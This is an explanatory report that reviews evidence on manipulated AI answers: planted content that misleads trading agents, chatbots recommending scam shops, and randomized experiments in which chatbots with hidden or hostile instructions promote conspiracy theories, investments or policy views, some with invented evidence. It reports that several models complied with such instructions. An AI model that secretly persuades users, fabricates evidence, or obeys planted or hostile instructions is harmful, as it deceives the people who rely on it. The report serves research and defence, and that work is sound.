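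Markets were reacting to false news within minutes long before chatbots existed. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US stocks lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. On 7 April 2025 a false headline about a 90-day pause in US tariffs turned a steep fall in the S&P 500 index into a gain of more than 3%, which disappeared after the White House denied the report.

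None of these cases involved a manipulated AI answer. Prices mostly recovered once people learned the truth, so investors who did nothing lost little, while anyone who sold Emulex at the bottom took a real loss. An agent that trades within seconds is more likely to take such a loss. Some people also profit from these falls. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about the landowner Farmland Partners. The people behind the report had already bet that the company's shares would fall.

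### Safeguards missing from the simulations

Professional funds are harder to manipulate than the simulated agents. Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, points out that these funds typically take their news from official feeds, so an attacker would first have to break into the feed. The Associated Press hack shows that attackers can compromise a trusted source, but doing so is much harder than posting on social media. A firm can also convert look-alike letters into standard ones before its model reads them, but Rizvani's team assumed nobody did this.

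Firms can use controls outside the model to limit position sizes and losses, and their staff can stop a program that misbehaves. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Academic designs for trading systems lack many of these protections. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 of them and found none that described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss limit outside the model. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) reports that most research systems do not account for the quality of their news sources.

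*Fake News, Real Crashes* tested dividing the work among several models as a safeguard. Three analyst models sent reports to a fourth, which compared them before a trader model acted. On a smaller set of attacks, this cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated as equals instead, the rate was 74%, apparently because the debate led them to agree on the false story.

The simulations may also understate some risks because they mainly used large companies. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites evidence that a model's scores for headlines predict price reactions best for smaller stocks and bad news. Other coverage would also be less likely to contradict a false report about a small company. Amateur investors who connect an agent to a brokerage account are unlikely to have a professional fund's controls. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed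 27 people who work in financial technology and concluded that the threat was realistic, but this is opinion about what is plausible, not evidence that attacks are happening.

### Advice from a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot where to put their savings have fewer protections than a fund. Live AI tools sometimes repeat companies' promotional material as advice, as the BBC found with gold-backed retirement accounts. The BBC did not measure how often this happens or show that any saver lost money this way. Kiplinger's *How AI Chatbots Can Secretly Give Biased Advice* describes a small firm's cryptocurrency loss, but this is a hypothetical example from Microsoft.

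No published test appears to have measured how often planted pages about realistic investment choices change a live chatbot's advice. The closest is the Cornell Tech experiment with altered Reddit previews, which had little success promoting an invented cryptocurrency investment.

Other tests measure something different:

- The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that AI models recommended it in up to 100% of runs. "Up to" gives only the highest result, and the test was about recommending businesses in general. About half the suggested brands also changed when the researchers asked the same question twice.
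- Earlier studies cited in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) drew misleading financial advice from models with adversarial prompts. In those studies the person typing the prompt was the attacker, so they don't show what an honest saver would be told.
- Google DeepMind studied whether chatbots can influence people's investment choices, but it instructed its chatbots to do so and did not mislead them with planted pages.

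Chatbots also give poor financial advice without any manipulation. The British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions each, on subjects including personal finance. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT did not correct the mistake in the question and gave advice that could have led the saver to break tax rules.

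### Would customers empty their accounts?

A false rumour can harm a bank, because a bank can't pay all its depositors at once. In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of how AI could start such a rumour. They used AI to create false headlines and jokes suggesting that customers' money was not safe, then showed them to 500 UK bank customers. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely.

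These answers measure intentions. Saying one would move money takes no effort, but moving it means opening another account, switching regular payments and perhaps losing interest on savings. During a real rumour, people would also see the bank's denial and could ask friends or staff. Deposit insurance gives most customers little reason to rush. The researchers showed the false content to everyone in the study, whereas most customers of a real bank might never see it.

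The study also estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. If we assume that £10 buys 2,000 views and that the average viewer has £10,000 in the bank, then 100 viewers, or one in 20, would have to empty their accounts after seeing one advertisement. That is hard to believe, since most people don't click on an advertisement they see.

The study tested AI as a way to write rumours that then spread through social media, and did not examine chatbots' answers. An AI search tool might give the regional bank's customer a false confirmation of a rumour or a useful correction. Nobody seems to have tested which is more likely during a real bank rumour, or how many customers would then withdraw money.

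In the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, a US lender, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had itself announced large losses, so the case shows how quickly depositors can act on true information, but it is weak evidence about false rumours.

### Chatbots that recommend fake shops

Fake shops are a more direct way to make money from AI answers, because the seller only needs a shopper to pay. In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% of answers overall.

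Not all of these answers sent shoppers to the risky site:

| What the answer did | Share of answers with a risky site | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the site | 57% | 5% |
| Showed it without comment | 34% | 3% |
| Warned against it | 9% | 1% |

ChatGPT warned shoppers most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. In one example, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's products were genuine.

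Podqi sells counterfeit protection to brands, so it benefits if they see chatbots as a threat. It also defined risky sites broadly. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake stores"), explains that the definition included shops impersonating brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. Shoppers can't lose money at an abandoned address now, but a scammer could buy it later and benefit from the chatbot's existing recommendation.

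The rate of risky addresses also depended on the questions. Podqi asked about alternative sellers and regional websites as well as ordinary shops, and 16% of answers to questions about local sites or international delivery contained risky addresses. Chatbots sometimes made up a regional shop for a brand that had none, which is an ordinary error unless someone has set up a fake shop for the chatbot to find. Podqi's percentages therefore combine scams, possible counterfeits and the models' own mistakes, and do not show how many scammers were deliberately targeting AI tools.

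Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which fits the pattern of data voids. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds. Antipov reports that Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their protections, while Perplexity pointed to good results in independent tests. The study has no data on how many people visited the sites or lost money.

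Other evidence suggests that the problem Podqi describes is real, even though it suits the company's business. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's results. Some were copies of well-known brands' defunct websites, designed to steal customers' banking details.

Shoppers who follow a chatbot's link to a fake store can still notice an odd web address or an impossible discount before they pay, but they lose that chance when an AI agent buys for them. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned before Black Friday that such agents often can't tell copied shops from real ones.

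### What supervisors have said, and what they could trace

Financial supervisors have so far warned mainly about AI systems making the same mistake at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make market shocks worse. According to Wang and Saxena, by mid-2026 the Bank was publicly warning that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026 Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets.

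In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority warned ordinary investors directly that AI tools can give inaccurate or misleading investment advice. These warnings all concern possible harm, and none includes a reported loss caused by planted content.

As of early December 2026, no supervisor, exchange or court appears to have publicly traced a market loss to a manipulated AI answer. Proving such a link would require a copy of the false item, a record showing that the model had processed it, the trade that followed and a good estimate of what the program would have done otherwise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that nearly all the research trading systems it reviewed kept no record of the inputs used for each decision. Professional firms may keep better logs, but Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down their AI models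 or a procedure for reporting failures. A sudden fall on the scale of 2013 would be much harder to miss than small losses, which could go unrecognised, especially in a program that is still making a profit, as Rizvani's was after most attacks.

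## Experiments on whether people believe the answer

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it, and audits don't measure whether anyone does. Researchers test belief with randomized experiments, in most of which a chatbot argues for a position over several minutes. A manipulated answer is usually a paragraph or two that a person reads once, so these results don't apply to it directly.

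### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard design, participants rate a claim, for example from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then assign each person at random to a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to a control group, and everyone rates the claim again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group changes more than chance would explain, the treatment caused it:

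effect = average change in the treatment group − average change in the control group

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers rate how likely it is that the small regional bank is in trouble, before and after reading an AI answer. Half of them read an answer with one false sentence about blocked withdrawals, and their average rating rises from 30 to 42. The other half read the same answer without that sentence, and their average rises from 30 to 33, perhaps because the question itself made them uneasy. The false sentence has an effect of 12 − 3 = 9 points. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points beforehand, that is 0.36 SD, close to what counts as large in political persuasion.

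An average increase of 9 points could mean that every customer became slightly more worried or, worse for the bank, that one in ten went from calm to near certainty.

What an experiment measures depends as much on the control group as on the treatment. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that anyone judging chatbots should always ask "Compared to what?" If participants in the control group read nothing, the experiment measures whether an answer changes beliefs at all. If they read an honest answer, it isolates the effect of the manipulation. If they use a search engine, it tests whether people would do better without the chatbot.

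### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could take part. They then had a short typed conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

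The experiment had no control group. In earlier studies with the same method, people who talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs, so the team treated the full change in belief from before to after the conversation as the AI's effect.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Their belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The median conversation took about five minutes. The safeguards in the ordinary GPT-4o made little difference. Among the 814 people who talked to that version, belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

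The 13.6-point rise is 1.19 standard deviations (SD), about three times what counts as a large effect in politics. Most of that comes from how participants were selected. They all started near the middle of the scale, so the SD was only about 11 points (13.6 ÷ 1.19). Among people with all kinds of views, the SD might be 25 to 30 points, and the same rise would then be about half an SD, which is still large.

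Very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In that case, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The chatbot could persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it fully convinced few.

Participants also rated the arguments of the chatbot that promoted the theories as stronger and more informative than those of the chatbot that debunked them, and they did not consider it more biased. A false answer may therefore increase a person's trust in the tool.

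### What a correction undid

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o, given the full transcript of the first, rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

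This correction was much better than a real user is likely to get. It came immediately, participants had to complete it, and it addressed the specific claims they had just read. A bank customer who got a false answer on Monday might see a general denial on Wednesday, or nothing. Because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct everyone, they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

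### Telling the chatbot to stick to the truth

In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the increase in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it debunked them stayed at 11.0. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

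When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under this rule, it had 64% of its usual effect, and only a small share of its claims were false. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, a practice called paltering. A fact-checker would find little to correct, as with slanted answers about political candidates.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed invented evidence.

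| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | Its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and debunked the theory, so developers can evidently build a model that resists such a hostile system prompt. The other three shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much. Claude had the largest effect, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini. In this small comparison, a higher share of false claims did not make a model more persuasive.

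Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A false answer may therefore change what people think without leading many of them to spread it.

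People who trusted AI more changed their minds more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political leaning and age made no reliable difference.

### A hidden goal and a dollar to invest

Google DeepMind's experiments more closely resemble a tampered system prompt, because the chatbot had a goal that participants didn't know about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro. Both versions of its instructions gave it a side to argue for. One told it to use manipulative tactics, such as fear, guilt and false urgency, and the other told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

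The control group turned over cards with written arguments that also favoured one side. The studies measure the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading, so the full effect of biased information could be larger.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. After the conversation, they could change the split before the researchers locked it. They then received a bonus of £1 in the UK or $1 in the US, which they could keep or invest according to their final split. The researchers told them that an investment might double, hold its value or halve. No money was actually invested, and participants learned this afterwards.

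| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a side | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: gave up some of a bonus to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

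The rows on switching count only people who had started on the other side.

In finance, 531 of 1,020 people with the cards invested money, compared with 713 of 1,144 with the manipulative chatbot. That is about 10 more people in every 100, or an increase of a fifth in the share who invested. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 1.52, which compares the odds of investing with the chatbot (713 to 431) to the odds with the cards (531 to 489) and is easy to misread as 52% more investors.

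Investing the bonus also doesn't show that someone followed the chatbot's advice. People who invested it were counted whichever split they had chosen, even if it went against the advice, so some may just have felt more confident after talking the decision through. The switching figures are better evidence that the advice worked, though they involve imaginary money and funds nobody could have known anything about.

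Outside finance, donations and supplement trials did not differ significantly between the chatbots and the cards. The health cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an effect measured in one country may not hold in another.

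Researchers have also found effects on behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 people in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, reports that petition signing and donations increased after conversations with AI.

### Why more manipulation didn't work better

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the one told only which side to argue. Yet the two versions changed about as many minds on policy, with no statistically significant differences between them.

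The most likely explanation is that ordinary one-sided argument, which both versions used heavily, produced most of the change. Some tactics may also have backfired. Participants changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The judge also matched human raters only 57% of the time on borderline cases, and such a noisy measure would hide a modest link between the tactics and the change.

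This is discouraging for anyone trying to detect tampered chatbots. A filter that looked for threats and guilt trips would miss most of the replies, and an operator could write only "favour this side" into the system prompt and lose little influence over policy views.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The largest study of AI persuasion also suggests that a chatbot's influence comes mainly from the number of facts it gives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points out of 100, while an August 2024 version moved them by 8.6.

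This is also the only one of the three large studies to measure how long the effect lasted. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

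Those extra facts were less reliable. Another AI model rated the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when models were trying to pack in evidence:

| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
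| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, about one of which was inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasiveness did not improve. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good evidence when they have to produce a lot of it quickly.

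That trade-off may be fading. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg's study, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. However, this result comes from only one model at one time.

These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone planning a manipulated answer, because readers respond to claims that look factual and can't check them as they read. But true claims work at least as well, so an honest answer with as much detail should be just as convincing.

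Persuasive models are also within reach of people with little money. The team had a small open model, which can run on a laptop, draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Safeguards from the small model's developer would not stop a manipulator who ran their own copy.

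### One answer instead of a debate

Hackenburg's team also had some people read a single 200-word message written by AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the message had an effect of about 7 points in both cases. This is probably the best available guide to how persuasive a one-sided AI summary would be, though the message argued openly for a position and a summary normally looks neutral.

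In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied short answers that people read without replying. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions before and after seeing an AI response, and varied how detailed the response was and how confident it sounded. For factual claims, the AI was always right, although participants didn't know this.

Correct judgements of the factual claims rose from 63% to 80% after participants saw a correct AI answer, so the AI removed a little under half of the errors. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and nearly all reported at least moderate trust in AI, so a casual reader might learn even less from the answer.

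Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed the most minds. Very confident answers shifted how strongly people held their views but were less likely to reverse them. A planted claim therefore takes its most effective form when a chatbot states it in its usual neutral tone, with a few figures and a named source.

In 19% of all responses, people moved away from the AI's position. The share fell to 12% when Wu and colleagues measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had argued for, which means many of them had misread it. Careless reading protects some people from a false answer, but they may also miss a caveat that comes late in the text.

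This experiment can't show what a false answer would have done, but Wu and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues that tested AI explanations presenting false claims as true and true claims as false. These deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, truth and falsehood were about equally persuasive on average. One possible reason for the difference is that an accurate explanation often confirms what a person already thinks, leaving less room for change. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Sabour and colleagues, in which an assistant with hidden aims made people significantly more likely to choose harmful options than a neutral assistant did.

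The Commonplace describes two shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 people, in which the researchers picked products at random to be "sponsored". Chatbots steered people to these products at nearly three times the rate of a traditional search, and few people noticed. The random selection rules out the possibility that the sponsored products were better.

AI can influence people's views even when they haven't asked it a question. In a study summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Those whose software suggested biased ways to finish their sentences later expressed views closer to the AI's position.

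### The benefit that tampering takes away

Chatbots that haven't been tampered with can make people's beliefs more accurate. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in which talking to AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the web did. A manipulated answer therefore does more harm than creating a false belief, because the person also misses the correction an honest answer would have given.

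However, an honest answer does not always help people judge the news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, yet readers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did help. The experiment involved 2,159 people and 40 headlines, half of them true, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. Even a tool that identifies most false headlines can do harm by making readers doubt true ones.

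Reviews that pool many experiments are less common for manipulated answers than for AI-written misinformation in general. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a review of 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people rated AI-written text as more accurate and credible but were more sceptical of images and video. Better models could explain the trend, as could changes in the topics and participants that researchers chose.

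Many studies compare how well AI and humans persuade people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes their findings as inconsistent. For misinformation, it matters more whether AI makes people's beliefs more or less accurate. The AI Trials Observatory, by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, reviews randomized trials to address this question and is designed to be updated continually.

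### What a warning does

A few sentences of warning can weaken a chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. All participants then talked to a model instructed to change their minds about housing policy in one experiment and one of 15 political questions in the other.

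The warning reduced attitude change by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 59%, when the percentage reductions were averaged across topics. When the results were pooled in points instead, the warning took about 2 points off an average change of 8.4 in the control groups, or about a quarter. Both calculations show a benefit, but they differ because the chatbots' effect varied widely between topics, and a small reduction in points is a large percentage of a small effect.

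In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This worked no better than the general warning. This result is useful because a company can show everyone a general warning but can't tell people the direction of a manipulation it hasn't noticed.

General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was well targeted. The evidence for that is thin, because every chatbot in their experiments was designed to persuade, so they could not test whether warned people would also discount an honest answer. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives some reason for concern. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its influence, even though nearly all of its claims were accurate. Kanaan and colleagues saw a similar drawback when they warned AI assistants.

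Warnings don't always work. In the shopping experiments, simple "Sponsored" labels did not meaningfully reduce the steering. A label on one product among several is easy to overlook, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before they started. A warning that appears above every answer may also become less effective as people get used to it, which a single-session experiment can't measure.

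Suspicion seems to protect people even without a warning. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it, in line with Costello's results on trust. But a person who distrusts every answer also benefits less from accurate ones.

### Paid readers and ordinary ones

These experiments probably produced larger effects than would occur in daily life, because participants were paid and most had to keep talking for a minimum number of messages. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey. Velez and colleagues found only small effects when they tested covert persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary use.

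Participants also had little chance to check what they read. In DeepMind's policy studies, the researchers forbade them to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the charity asking for donations didn't exist. The funds and supplements were also invented, so participants were in a complete data void, whereas a real saver can look up a real fund.

The researchers usually chose the topic as well. Costello's participants picked their own, but only undecided people could take part, and they are easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics. Participants gave most of their ratings within minutes of the conversation. If the effect of a single message fades as quickly as that of GPT-4o's conversations did, it would fall from 7 points to about 3 after a month.

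Other differences could make a manipulated answer more effective than these results suggest. A person who asks an AI search tool about a bank wants information and has no reason to expect an argument, so they might not think of a warning about persuasion. They may also act on the answer within minutes, long before the belief would have faded a month later.

Few experiments have tested the most realistic case, a single false sentence in an otherwise good answer. The accurate sentences around it might make it more believable, or readers might skip it. Researchers could give people real questions and answers that are identical except for the false sentence, let them open the links, and ask what they believe right away and again a week later. Without such a test, any estimate of how many readers would believe a planted claim about the bank, including the 25% in the earlier example, is a guess.

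## What happens in ordinary use: a field experiment and usage data

In single-session experiments, every participant has a persuasive conversation. In daily life, someone has to raise the subject first, and most people use chatbots for other things, such as homework or running a business. To measure how much difference this makes, Velez and colleagues, of Columbia and Yale universities, gave thousands of American voters a working assistant with a hidden goal and let them choose what to talk about for eight weeks.

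### An assistant with a private goal

The team built its own chatbot platform, with web search and voice features, and ran it on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used an ordinary version for four weeks, long enough to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

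- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, a secret instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** the assistant had no such instruction, but at the end a chatbot inside a survey openly argued against the person's view.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction, and the final survey chat was about autumn.

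The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. If another model flagged a closing paragraph on basic income as forced, the platform deleted it before the participant saw it.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should be easy because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects to everyday worries. On the platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

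Even so, after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end. Overall, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

### A tenth of the effect

| | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
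|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% interval for the hidden effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The effect is statistically significant because the team preregistered a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

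In the third row, one survey question stands in for a ballot proposal. The estimated effect is 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the real effect on votes could be zero. Velez and colleagues still warn that effects this small could matter in a close election. If a fifth of one million voters used a tampered assistant and it persuaded 1% of them, it would sway 2,000 votes. But the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and many voters would talk to an assistant less often.

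### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the hidden-persuasion group, including people who never heard the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the team divided it by the difference in exposure between the groups:

effect of being assigned = share reached × effect on those reached

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

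The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 0.068. The 51 percentage points include only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention because some mentions were neutral or hedged. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never had such a conversation.

If the people who heard the argument had moved as much as those in the open conversation, the group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. The argument's rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and its smaller effect on the people who heard it accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

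One likely reason is that they heard little of it. In conversations where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. When arguing against the policy, the assistant often began by acknowledging its benefits. The models were able to persuade people in a separate survey experiment, where one counter-argument from DeepSeek moved views on basic income by 0.56 SD and one from Claude moved them by 0.82 SD.

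The hidden persuasion also had more time to wear off, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a participant might have heard the hidden argument weeks before being surveyed. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the subgroup afterwards and because membership depended on what people happened to discuss.

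Nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted, because the team cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later when the hidden effect turned out to be so small. If the open effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg's study, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month, still twice the hidden effect on the people reached.

Repetition did not make up for the short messages. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to make persuasive arguments. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard an average of 1.87 arguments and the third with the fewest heard 0.78, but the first group's views changed no more than the second's. This is weak evidence about heavy repetition, since even the more exposed group heard fewer than two arguments on average in eight weeks.

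### What participants noticed

People in the hidden-instruction group rated the platform as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. Both differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and barely reached statistical significance. Such a small average could mean that a few people became quite suspicious while most noticed nothing. The open conversation raised the same ratings about ten times as much.

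The hidden-persuasion group was also a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that companies would therefore risk losing users if they persuaded them secretly. That is plausible, but participants' behaviour did not show it. The hidden-persuasion group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the payments gave participants a reason to stay. Participants had also agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

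This commercial deterrent applies only to the company that runs the chatbot. Someone who plants a web page loses nothing if users become annoyed with the chatbot that repeats it.

### From an opinion to a false fact

Unlike Velez's participants, a bank customer who asks whether the bank is in trouble has raised the subject, so the tool can introduce the planted claim immediately. The claim may be the main point of the answer, whereas basic income was an aside in a conversation about something else. The customer may also know nothing that contradicts the claim. Opinions on basic income depend partly on a person's values, while a report of blocked withdrawals is a claim about an event.

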